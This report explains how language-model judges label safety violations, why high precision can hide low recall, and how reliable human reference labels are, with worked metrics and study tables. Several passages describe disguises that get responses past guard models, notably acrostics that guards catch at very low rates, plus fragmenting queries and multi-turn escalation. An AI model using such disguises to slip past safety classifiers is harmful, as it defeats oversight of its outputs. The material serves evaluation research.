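# How reliably language-model judges label safety errors, and why high precision can hide low recall

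## What does a language-model judge do when it labels a safety error?

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's output. In safety evaluation, it reads a request and the model's response, then labels whether the response breaks a written policy. A response that does is called a safety error, or violation. The policy describes content the model should not produce, such as instructions for theft or encouragement of self-harm. Evaluators run a judge over thousands of responses and publish the share it flags as the model's violation rate. In red teaming, where evaluators write requests to provoke violations, they usually publish this share as an attack success rate.

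### Why judges replaced human graders

People can do this grading, and their labels remain the standard for checking a judge, but there are often too many responses to grade by hand. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) present a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons that covers 12 categories of hazard. They write that human grading of every response would typically give the best labels, but that it does not scale and makes judgments hard to repeat. They used a group of language models instead and had people rate a small percentage of the responses as a check. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses, or 5% of the total. Grading everything by hand would have required about 60,000 labels.

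The usual name for this method, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". The paper found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But its annotators were choosing the better of two chatbot answers, so the result is weak evidence that a model can recognise a policy violation. Safety researchers have probably used model judges more for practical reasons than because of this result. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, justifies using GPT-4o as a judge partly by cost, scale, consistency and the small annotation budgets of academic groups.

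Most red-teaming papers now grade responses without human annotators. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences. Of these, 39 used trained safety classifiers, 35 used prompted language-model judges, 14 searched the responses for refusal phrases, and 13 used human annotation. Many papers combined methods.

### One label, step by step

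Llama Guard, a judge that Meta released in December 2023, is a simple example of the procedure. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that tells them to go to the zoo and steal one.

The judge's input has four parts, in order: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions of what each covers, the conversation, and the required form of the answer. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which documents a later version of the model, requires the conversation to include the user's request even when only the response is under assessment, because the request supplies context, such as the fact that "one" in the response "Steal one" refers to a tiger.

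Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If it writes "unsafe", it adds another line listing the categories that the response violates. For the tiger answer, it should write "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning.

There is a number behind that word. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), and before each token it computes a probability for every candidate. Evaluators can read off the probability of the first token and use it as a score. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, does this with judges that answer Yes or No to the question of whether a response is harmful:

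p(harm) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Dividing by the combined probability of Yes and No excludes any probability the model gave to other words. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.30 to Yes and 0.50 to No, then p(harm) is 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375.

A threshold turns the score into a flag, as Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes. The response in this example passes with a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged with a threshold of 0.3. Many evaluators don't set a threshold and instead use the label the judge writes. If the judge always writes the more likely of two labels, this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

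Other judges give grades instead of a yes or no, so someone has to decide which grades count as a violation. The guard model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels responses as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial responses as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. The choice of cutoff can change the results a good deal. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5, and the same scores gave an attack success rate of 4.6% when a 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

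### Risky requests and violating responses

The safety of a request is easy to confuse with the safety of its answer. In the tiger example, the correct label for the request is "safe" because asking how to buy a tiger is harmless, and only the answer contains a violation.

Safety tests mostly produce the opposite case, in which the request is risky but the response is safe because the model declines. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, built a Chinese benchmark around the distinction between risky requests and unsafe responses. They derived 538 plainly worded queries from the risks listed in a safety policy and put them to four models. Between 0.93% and 3.35% of the responses were unsafe, depending on the model. A grader who looked only at the requests would have learned almost nothing about how the models behaved. When the researchers disguised the same queries,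 for instance by splitting them into fragments or placing them in a story, the unsafe share rose to between 11.68% and 30.05%.

Judging only the response also causes errors. OpenAI's moderation classifier, one of the tools that Wan and colleagues tested, scored each response without the request. It flagged 34 responses from Llama 3 that the human annotator had not counted as successful attacks. A search for refusal phrases identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

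A judge therefore needs both texts, and its label applies to the response. A response can be a violation even when the task looks mechanical. Under the rules of Yang and colleagues, a faithful translation of forbidden content is a violation because the harmful meaning still reaches the user.

### Types of judge

The easiest judge to set up is a general chat model with a grading prompt. Gao tells the model it is a strict content-safety classifier, shows it the harmful behaviour the user requested and the response, and asks whether the response complies by providing harmful content. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses one short instruction of this kind for six benchmarks. Such a prompt contains very little policy, so what the judge counts as harmful has to come mostly from the chat model's earlier training.

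A guard model is a judge that developers have fine-tuned for safety classification by training an existing model further on labelled examples. Meta made the first Llama Guard from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. It trained the model on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by its in-house red team. The Qwen Team trained its guard models on more than 1.19 million samples, some from human annotators and some synthetic. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that in the traditional form of this approach, the classifier is not given the policy. It has to infer the rules from the examples, and developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

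OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is also a fine-tuned model, but it takes the policy as an input every time it labels something. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four sections: instructions, definitions of terms, criteria that separate violating from permitted content, and short examples close to the boundary. The model reasons through this text before it answers. The developer can ask for a bare 0 or 1, a category, or a label with reasons. To change what counts as a violation, the developer edits the policy and runs the model again.

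This flexibility has drawbacks. In an internal test, OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 46.3% for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model and 32.5% for the general model it was built from. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Newer work is reducing these drawbacks. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 4 billion parameters that reads policies at run time and scores 88.2 on a test with changing policies, close to the 88.8 scored by the much larger general model Gemma-4-26B.

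These types overlap. Llama Guard also has its list of categories in the prompt, and Inan and colleagues removed categories at random during training so that the model would learn to apply only those listed. A more important difference is the question each judge has to answer. With Gao's prompt, the judge decides whether the response complied with a harmful request, whereas Llama Guard 3 assesses whether the text is unsafe. Useless instructions for a forbidden task might count under one question but not the other, so some disagreements between judges come from different definitions rather than mistakes.

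### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Evaluators test a judge by comparing its labels with reference labels, usually the majority vote of several human annotators, who do not always agree. Throughout this report, a "positive" is a response that breaks the policy. Each response falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix.

In an invented example that later sections also use, a model produces 1,000 responses, of which 100 are violations. The judge catches 67 of the violations and misses 33. It also wrongly flags 4 safe responses.

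| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 67 true positives (TP) | 33 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Safe response | 4 false positives (FP) | 896 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 71 | 929 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts. N stands for the total number of responses.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
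| Precision | Share of flagged responses that are violations | TP / (TP + FP) | 67 / 71 = 94% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of violations that the judge flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 67 / 100 = 67% |
| Specificity | Share of safe responses left unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 896 / 900 = 99.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are correct | (TP + TN) / N | 963 / 1,000 = 96.3% |
| Prevalence | True share of violations | (TP + FN) / N | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
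| Raw violation rate | Share of responses that the judge flags | (TP + FP) / N | 71 / 1,000 = 7.1% |

Precision is the number of correctly flagged violations divided by the number of flags, and recall is that same number divided by all violations. The 33 missed violations therefore lower recall but don't affect precision. Accuracy can be misleading too, since a judge that never flagged anything would label 900 of these 1,000 responses correctly and score 90%.

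Some authors report error rates instead of recall and specificity. Ghosh and colleagues define the false-safe rate as the share of violations that the judge labels as safe. It equals one minus recall, or 33% here. The share of safe responses that the judge labels as violations equals one minus specificity, or 0.4%.

An evaluator who relied on the judge's raw count would report a violation rate of 7.1%, but the true rate is 10%. The judge missed 33 violations and raised 4 false alarms, so its count is 29 too low.

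### What depends on the labels

Researchers most often use the labels to calculate attack success rates. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported one. This rate determines whether a new attack or defence is considered effective, and any errors in the labels carry over into it.

Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of evaluator. Wan and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and gave the same responses to eight automatic evaluators. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used red-teaming benchmark, put the attack's success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation classifier reversed the order, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. Labels from a single human annotator gave similar rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but two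 papers that each relied on a different one of these classifiers could still have disagreed about which model better resisted the attack.

Errors of this size can also change a published grade. AILuminate divides a system's violation rate by that of a reference system. A ratio above 0.5 and below 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". Suppose the reference system in the invented example had a violation rate of 5%. The model's true rate of 10% would give a ratio of 2 and a grade of Fair, while the judge's estimate of 7.1% would give 1.42 and a grade of Good. In practice, the same judge also evaluates the reference system, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that to offset much of the error. This works only to the extent that the judge errs in similar proportion on both systems.

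Developers also use language-model judges in their own safety reports. OpenAI used language-model graders to produce the safety scores it published for gpt-oss-safeguard, which is itself a judge.

Developers also use safety labels to train models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in training data, then trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to chance performance. This classifier labels documents rather than responses, but it can make the same two kinds of error. A miss leaves harmful text in the training data, and a false alarm removes useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that even a poor classifier can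 filter effectively, given enough training compute, if developers lower its threshold to get fewer misses at the expense of more false alarms. The Qwen Team used its guard model as a feedback signal while training another model, where a violation the guard misses can earn the same reward as a safe answer.

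## How reliable are the human labels that judges are tested against?

A judge's measured recall depends on the reference labels as well as on the judge. In the example of 1,000 responses, the count of 33 missed violations relies on people having correctly identified all 100 violations. Annotators make mistakes, and they sometimes disagree because the policy doesn't settle the case.

### How people produce a reference label

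Usually, two or more annotators first read the policy and label each response independently. They should not see each other's labels or the judge's, since these could influence them. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a paper on refining hypotheses, used this procedure to check a judge. Its annotators also received the judge's exact prompt, so they and the judge were answering the same question.

Researchers then have to combine the labels, most simply by majority vote. *Tiny Moves* used a stricter rule, counting an error only when both annotators had flagged it. The choice of rule changes the number of violations in the reference set. If each annotator independently spots 90% of violations, the set will include 81% of them when two annotators must agree, 97% when two of three must agree, and 99% when a flag from either of two is enough, though this last rule also produces the most false alarms.

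Adjudication is a further step in which another person reviews the disagreements. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes that the adjudicator first work out whether the labels differ because of a labelling mistake, missing context, a badly written item or a real conflict between criteria. If nobody can settle an item, it stays in the dataset marked as ambiguous.

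One output from Reynolds's own tests shows how such a conflict arises. A model had to protect a dummy secret, the string "ALPHA-000". It refused to reveal the secret but repeated the string while explaining its refusal. Anyone who has to label that output either safe or unsafe must ignore the refusal or the leak.

A third label, such as "disputed" or "unsure", preserves this information. *SimBench* (2025) describes DICES, a dataset in which 173 raters from the United States and India judged the last chatbot reply in 990 conversations. They could answer that it was unsafe, that it was not, or that they were unsure. Researchers can also assign a disputed label whenever the annotators disagree.

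Dropping disputed responses before scoring a judge, on the grounds that they have no agreed answer, can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose that in the running example the annotators split on 40 of the 100 violations, and that the judge flagged only 17 of those 40. Without them, 60 violations remain, of which the judge flagged 50. Its recall rises from 67% to 83%, although its labels are the same. In real use the judge will still have to label borderline responses, and its violation rate will include them. Researchers who drop disputed cases should therefore report how many they dropped and how the judge labelled them.

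### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of responses to which two labellers give the same label. When one labeller supplies the reference labels, raw agreement equals accuracy. It is 96.3% for the judge in the running example and 90% for a judge that never flags anything. Both scores are high mainly because most responses are safe.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept its own label frequencies, Pe:

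κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

In the example, the reference labels mark 10% of responses as violations and the judge flags 7.1%. By chance, both labels would be "violation" for 0.10 × 0.071, or 0.7%, of responses and "safe" for 0.90 × 0.929, or 83.6%. Expected agreement is the sum, 84.3%.

κ = (0.963 − 0.843) / (1 − 0.843) ≈ 0.76

For the judge that never flags anything, observed and expected agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. *AdversaBench* (2026), a paper on automated red teaming, gives the usual interpretation: values above 0.8 are strong, and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are moderate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation", which is about 0.20 here.

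### Why kappa becomes unstable when violations are rare

Kappa depends on how well the judge works and how common violations are. In the table, the judge's recall stays at 67% and its specificity at 99.6%, and only the prevalence of violations changes.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.3% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 99.2% | 0.63 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.22 |

As violations become rarer, the agreement expected by chance approaches 100%. This shrinks the denominator in the formula for kappa, so each disagreement lowers kappa more. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the resulting combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990.

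In a small sample, one label can determine the result. Suppose annotators find 2 violations among 100 responses and the judge flags one response. Kappa is 0.66 if that response is one of the two violations and −0.01 if it isn't, although raw agreement is still 97% in the second case.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, a Gemini 3 Flash judge reached a kappa of 0.85 against human labels for one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare types. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to rarity. Rarity does contribute, but the judge probably also matched none of the few violations that people had found. With two labels, kappa is negative only when TP × TN is smaller than FP × FN. If nearly all cases are true negatives, this almost always means that there are no true positives.

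Researchers have tried several remedies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected measures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement alongside PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which are less affected when one label dominates. But a judge that never flags anything scores high on both. In the running example, it would score 0.80 on PABAK and 0.89 on AC1.

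*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends scoring judges by the average of recall and specificity. By this measure, the judge in the example scores 0.83 and the one that never flags scores 0.50. The paper also argues that agreement measures are unsuitable for choosing a judge, because they measure consistency between two labellers when the goal is accuracy against a known truth. Errors in the reference labels weaken that argument. Even so, for safety errors, reporting recall and specificity with the counts behind them is more informative than reporting any single agreement score.

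### A pilot with high agreement and few violations found

Reynolds's pilot, published in July 2026, tested whether models can tell which words in a prompt are instructions. One item asks for a summary of a webpage that contains a command to ignore the user. Three models each answered 18 items, which gave 54 outputs. Reynolds labelled 46 as compliant with the policy, 7 as non-compliant and 1 as ambiguous.

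A language-model judge agreed with 88.9% of these labels but found only 3 of the 7 non-compliant outputs. Labelling every output compliant would have produced 85.2% agreement. Kappa was 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.81. Reynolds calculated the interval by resampling the 18 items, since three answers to the same item are not independent. On a separate question about visible safety risk, the judge agreed with 72.2% of the labels, while always giving the most common label would have produced 79.6% agreement. The judge disagreed with Reynolds on all 11 outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky.

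Reynolds had two other models judge the same outputs. The smaller one, Mistral 7B, agreed with only 72.2% of the policy labels but found 5 of the 7 violations. An evaluator choosing between it and the first judge by raw agreement would have picked the first judge, which missed more violations. The larger model, Mistral Small, did best on both measures, with 92.6% agreement and 6 of 7 violations found. However, the prompts for all three judges described the expected behaviour for each item, and without that description Mistral Small found 3 of the 7 violations.

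The pilot is too small to estimate the recall of judges in general. The first judge graded some of its own outputs, and Reynolds alone wrote the items, the expected answers and the reference labels. At least one expected answer is doubtful. The item contained two conflicting colour instructions, then an instruction to follow "the previous instruction". Reynolds expected models to ask for clarification, but two answered blue and one answered green. The item is awaiting review by people who have not seen the outputs.

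### Full and partial compliance

Even people who know a policy well can disagree about where a violation begins. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a red-teaming platform that sorts responses into five categories. Full compliance gives the user the harmful capability, and partial compliance gives incomplete help that someone could still act on. The other three are direct refusals, indirect refusals and unusable responses.

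Two people labelled the same 50 responses, and their agreement on whether each was full compliance or anything less had a kappa of 0.56. The judge, GPT-5.2, reached 0.61 against human labels on a sample of 140. Because the samples differ, these figures do not show that the judge is more reliable than a person, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it is. When they also counted partial compliance as a success, kappa was higher between the two people (0.69) than between the judge and the human labels (0.57). The annotators were the paper's own authors, and outsiders would probably agree less.

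Published attack success rates also depend on how strictly success is defined. One attack, which escalates gradually over several turns, succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 27% of runs by the strict definition and 83% by the broad one.

At the strict boundary, this judge mostly erred by flagging too many responses, with a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.94 for full compliance. The researchers had deliberately included many responses that the judge had labelled as full or partial compliance, so the recall may not hold for ordinary responses. Reweighting the sample to match the usual mix of labels raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.67 without changing any label.

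Agreement was much higher in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, where people relabelled 1,000 items and reached a kappa of 0.84 with the benchmark's existing labels. They had to copy out the passage that supported each safety judgment, which may have made them more careful. This figure measures agreement between people and existing labels, so it is not directly comparable with the agreement between two people in *MUSE*.

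### Can a judge be wrong where people disagree?

One view is that human labels can be wrong, because the policy decides what counts as a violation and annotators can misread it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, compared a judge with one person who labelled 105 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge and the person chose the same category, out of six, for 72 responses (kappa 0.56). They differed most over "safe help", meaning limited assistance in place of a full answer. The person put 27 responses in that category, and the judge agreed on only 5 of them.

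The researchers then checked the 33 disagreements against the written definitions, with help from an AI tool, and found that both the judge and the person had made mistakes. The judge had labelled a joke as a refusal. The person had placed four responses in a category for treating outside text as data rather than instructions, though none of them clearly did so. A careful third reader can find the right answer to disagreements of this kind.

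Some responses have more than one reasonable label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that forcing annotators to choose one label hides this. An annotator who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible has to pick one, and a judge may tend to pick the other. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking annotators to select every label they consider reasonable. In a test with five commercial models judging whether text was toxic, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels.

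Combining human labels can also make a judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) studied judges of code summaries and commit messages. When the human raters disagreed, scoring against a pooled label often made the judges appear to match or surpass people. To address this, the paper grouped items by how much the raters agreed and compared judges with human raters within each group. Safety researchers also pool labels and could use the same method, though the paper did not study safety tasks.

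If the policy clearly covers a response, a judge's label that contradicts the policy is an error, even when careless annotators disagree with each other. If careful readers of the policy still disagree, the judge's label is better treated as one more opinion, and the researcher should report how many annotators chose each label. Whoever owns the policy can reduce the number of such cases by clarifying the rule.

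### Who labels, and what they know

A majority vote also depends on which annotators vote. Suppose 40% of all potential annotators would call a response a violation. Three annotators chosen at random would produce a majority for "violation" about 35% of the time, and 21 annotators would do so about 17% of the time. With only three votes, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a split reflects real disagreement about the response or one annotator's mistake.

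Some evidence suggests that the differences follow social groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) inferred the rules that different demographic groups seemed to apply when labelling. Rules found in only one group tended to apply to the items which that group labelled differently from the others. The paper does not claim that demographic identity causes the differences. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, groups differed in how harmful they rated the images and in how much more harm they expected for other people than for themselves. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that a diverse group of raters gave high harm scores more often to images that an automatic classifier had flagged for sexual content. The last two studies concern images, so they are weaker evidence about text. Still, a reference set labelled by a few similar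 people may reflect their standard more than a general one.

Annotators also need to know the context of a request. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much context changes human safety judgments. The researchers wrote two contexts for each of 450 risky-looking requests, one that made the request safe and one that made it unsafe. About 21 people labelled each of the 900 combinations. The researchers calculated in advance how many annotators they would need to detect a difference, whereas earlier studies had mostly relied on a few. Context had a substantial effect on the labels (p < 0.0001).

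According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, seven language models matched the human majority on between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of these items. The labels apply to requests in context rather than to responses, so the scores don't measure how well those models detect violations. Still, a reference label made without context may be wrong for the setting in which people use the model.

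The same problem probably affects responses. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a language model rate health and financial advice on a seven-point safety scale. Average scores fell from about 5 to about 3 when the model had information showing that the user was highly vulnerable. In one of their examples, fitness advice that suits a healthy adult runner could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Because the rater was a model, the result doesn't establish how much human labels would change.

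### How mistakes in the reference labels change measured recall

If researchers treat imperfect human labels as the truth, they measure only how well the judge agrees with the annotators. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for judges that check whether answers are correct. The same algebra applies to judges that check for violations.

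Suppose the annotators in the running example mark 90% of the 100 true violations and 2% of the 900 safe responses as violations, for a total of 90 + 18 = 108. Suppose also that, within each group, their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The judge flagged 67 true violations and 4 safe responses. The annotators marked about 60 of those 67 as violations, and almost none of the 4. Measured against their labels, the judge's recall falls from 67% to 56% (60 / 108), and its precision falls from 94% to 85% (60 / 71).

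The 18 safe responses that annotators wrongly marked as violations lower the judge's apparent recall, because it correctly left nearly all of them unflagged. Annotators also missed some violations, so some of the judge's correct flags count as false alarms and lower its apparent precision.

Annotators and judges may also miss the same violations, for example when the harm is subtle or takes expert knowledge to recognize. Suppose the annotators mark no false violations but miss 10 real ones, all among the 33 that the judge missed. The reference set then contains 90 violations, of which the judge flagged 67, so the judge's apparent recall rises from 67% to 74%. Shared errors like these make a judge look better than it is, and comparing it with the same annotators again won't reveal them. The C-SafeQA benchmark carries a related risk because language models helped produce its labels, and different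 models may miss the same violations.

If researchers know the annotators' error rates, and the mistakes are unrelated in the way described above, they can recover the judge's true recall. Let x be the number of true violations that the judge flagged and y the number of safe responses that it flagged. In the first example, the annotators marked 60.38 of the judge's 71 flags as violations (an expected count, so it need not be whole) and the other 10.62 as safe:

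0.90x + 0.02y = 60.38

0.10x + 0.98y = 10.62

The solution is x = 67 and y = 4. Annotators marked 10.8% of all responses as violations, so with the same error rates, the true prevalence is (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 10%. That gives 100 violations and a recall of 67%.

Choi and colleagues derive this correction but do not test it on real annotators, since their experiments use multiple-choice questions with known answers. The correction also requires a smaller set of responses with trustworthy labels to estimate the annotators' error rates, and uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the result. If each response has only one label and the error rates are unknown, researchers generally cannot determine the true rate without further assumptions, so they need repeated labels or adjudication for at least part of the sample.

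## What precision and recall do judges reach on human-labelled responses?

The judges in the table below range from 24% to 94% in precision and from 6% to 99% in recall. Some miss most violations, while others find nearly all of them but also flag many safe responses.

The figures come from five studies published in 2026. Gao scored four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, and Yang and colleagues scored seven guard models on their Chinese benchmark, C-SafeQA. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues) checked a judge that graded answers to spoken requests. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues) checked a judge that looked for leaked information and other violations in an AI office assistant's emails. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues) checked a judge that decided whether a flight-booking assistant had followed its operator's rules.

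| Study | Judge | Responses | Reference labels | Violations | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | HarmBench classifier (fine-tuned) | 596 | Majority of three people | 45% | 53% | 84% | 97% |
| Gao | Phi-3.5-mini (prompted) | 596 | Same | 45% | 36% | 81% | 65% |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 596 | Same | 45% | 8% | 94% | 17% |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-3B (prompted) | 596 | Same | 45% | 3% | 89% | 6% |
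| Yang and colleagues | YuFeng-XGuard (fine-tuned) | 35,043 | Language models, partly checked by experts | 20% | 23% | 56% | 64% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe (fine-tuned) | 35,043 | Same | 20% | 15% | 63% | 45% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as unsafe (fine-tuned) | 35,043 | Same | 20% | 24% | 50% | 60% |
| Yang and colleagues | WildGuard (fine-tuned) | 34,932 | Same | 20% | 7% | 65% | 23% |
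| Lin and colleagues | Mistral 7B (fine-tuned) | 500 | Blinded annotators | 37% | 45% | 81% | 98% |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (prompted) | 855 | Human annotator | 21% | 34% | 61% | 99% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Language model (prompted) | 207 | Two of the paper's authors | 20% | 77% | 24% | 90% |

The "Violations" column gives the share of responses that the reference labels mark as violations, and "Flagged" gives the share that the judge marks as violations. The "Flagged" figures for Gao and for Yang and colleagues are calculated from the published results. Precision falls as violations become rarer, even if the judge's recall and specificity stay the same, so precision figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

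### One classifier and three prompted models

Gao's responses come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier. The published rates imply that about 270 of the 596 responses were violations, so each judge's counts can be calculated.

The HarmBench classifier found 263 of the 270 violations but also flagged 52 safe responses. Qwen2.5-7B found only 47 violations and flagged 3 safe responses. Its precision was 94%, the same as the judge's in the running example, but it missed 83% of the violations. Phi-3.5-mini found 175 violations and flagged 41 safe responses. Qwen2.5-3B flagged 18 responses, 16 of them correctly. Its accuracy was 57.1%, barely above the 54.7% a judge would get by flagging nothing.

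An evaluator could have published an attack success rate of 53%, 36%, 8% or 3% for these same responses, depending on the judge. The rate was 45% according to the human labels.

The low recall figures are a poor estimate for judges in general. The three prompted models are small, and Gao ran them with quantized weights, which are stored in fewer bits to save memory. The quantized classifier reproduced 98.7% of the original classifier's predictions, but Gao did not report a similar check for the prompted models. Gao gave all three the same short, untuned prompt and acknowledges that its wording may explain some of the misses. The study also covers only one dataset, which belongs to the same benchmark as the classifier and may therefore suit it. The results establish that a judge can have high precision and very low recall, but not how often this happens with larger models and better prompts.

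Gao concludes that the fine-tuned classifier flags too much, while prompted models miss too much. The paper recommends a fine-tuned classifier for scoring attacks. The other studies in the table don't support this as a general rule.

### Seven guard models on Chinese responses

All seven guard models that Yang and colleagues tested on responses to the disguised queries in C-SafeQA missed more than a third of the violations. The test covered 35,043 responses, including 7,040 violations, after the researchers set aside those with a disputed reference label.

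YuFeng-XGuard had the highest recall, at 64%. WildGuard had the highest precision, at 65%, but its recall was only 23%. Recall was between 43% and 47% for Llama Guard 4, MD-Judge and PolyGuard, and 26% for NemoGuard.

PolyGuard did worse than chance. It flagged 43% of the violations but 69% of the safe responses, so only 14% of the responses it flagged were violations, compared with 20% of all responses. On three disguises that ask the model to play an unrestricted role, it flagged nearly every safe response. It may have been judging the request rather than the response.

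A plausible violation rate is weak evidence that a judge labels responses correctly. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 23% of responses when the true rate was 20%, but it missed about 2,570 violations and flagged about 3,480 safe responses. These errors largely cancelled out in the total.

#### Outputs that are neither safe nor unsafe

Yang and colleagues record Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as "disputed". When disputed outputs were counted as safe, Qwen3Guard had a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 7%. Counting them as unsafe raised recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 15%.

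With the change, the judge caught about 1,040 more violations but wrongly flagged about 2,270 more safe responses, because there were about four times as many safe responses as violations. The raw violation rate rose from 15% to 24%, so the evaluator's treatment of this one label determined whether the judge understated or overstated the true rate of 20%.

The better choice depends on the purpose. About 31% of the disputed outputs were violations, so a team that has people review each flag might accept the extra work. A researcher who wants an accurate violation rate would have to correct the result either way.

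#### How recall varies with the form of the response

The guards did worst on acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines or passages spell out a hidden message. When queries asked the model to write lines whose first characters formed a risky phrase, the guards caught between 0.67% and 13.81% of the resulting violations. When queries hid a short answer in the first characters of separate passages and asked the model to extract it, recall ranged from 1.33% to 26.43%.

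Yang and colleagues suggest that an acrostic scatters the harmful words across the text, so a judge that relies on familiar words and phrases has little to recognize. Their experiment did not test this explanation separately.

Acrostic tasks produced 1,722 of the 7,040 violations, nearly a quarter, and lowered the overall figures considerably. The published ranges imply that YuFeng-XGuard found between 77% and 84% of the violations in the other 19 types of disguised query, compared with 64% overall.

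Other disguises mainly produced false alarms. When queries split a risky statement into pieces and asked the model to reassemble it, the seven guards had a median false positive rate of 42% on the safe responses. The median was 32% when queries hid the statement by inserting extra characters. A single precision or recall figure for C-SafeQA averages over all these cases.

#### How far to trust the C-SafeQA labels

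Most of the reference labels come from language models. Three models first labelled each response. When all three agreed, the researchers accepted the label, and experts inspected a random 20% of these cases. When they disagreed, a fourth model reviewed the response. Experts then inspected 40% of the cases in which two of the three models had agreed and 80% of those in which all three differed. When an expert inspected a response, the expert's label replaced the models' label.

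The guards' policies also differ from the one used for the reference labels. The reference labels follow the researchers' internal policy, whereas each guard ran with its own recommended input template. In one example, a user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that talk of its dangers only creates panic. The model translates it faithfully, which violates the researchers' rule on translations. MD-Judge labelled the response unsafe, but YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe.

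Yang and colleagues treat this as a failure to consider the meaning of the translated text, but the label could also be reasonable under a policy that doesn't prohibit such statements. The low recall figures therefore probably reflect both real misses and differences in definition. They still show what would happen if an evaluator used one of these guards unadapted to enforce a policy like this one.

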